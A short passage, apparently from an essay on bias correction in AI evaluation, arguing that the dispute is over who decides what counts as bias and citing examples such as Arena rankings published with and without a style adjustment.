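The objection is therefore more about who decides how to interpret choices than about whether to interpret them. Ferrara and colleagues recommend involving the people affected when deciding what counts as bias. Developers can also show people a proposed correction and let them reject it, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did. Li and colleagues published Arena's rankings with and without the style adjustment, so readers who like long, well-formatted answers could still use the unadjusted rankings.
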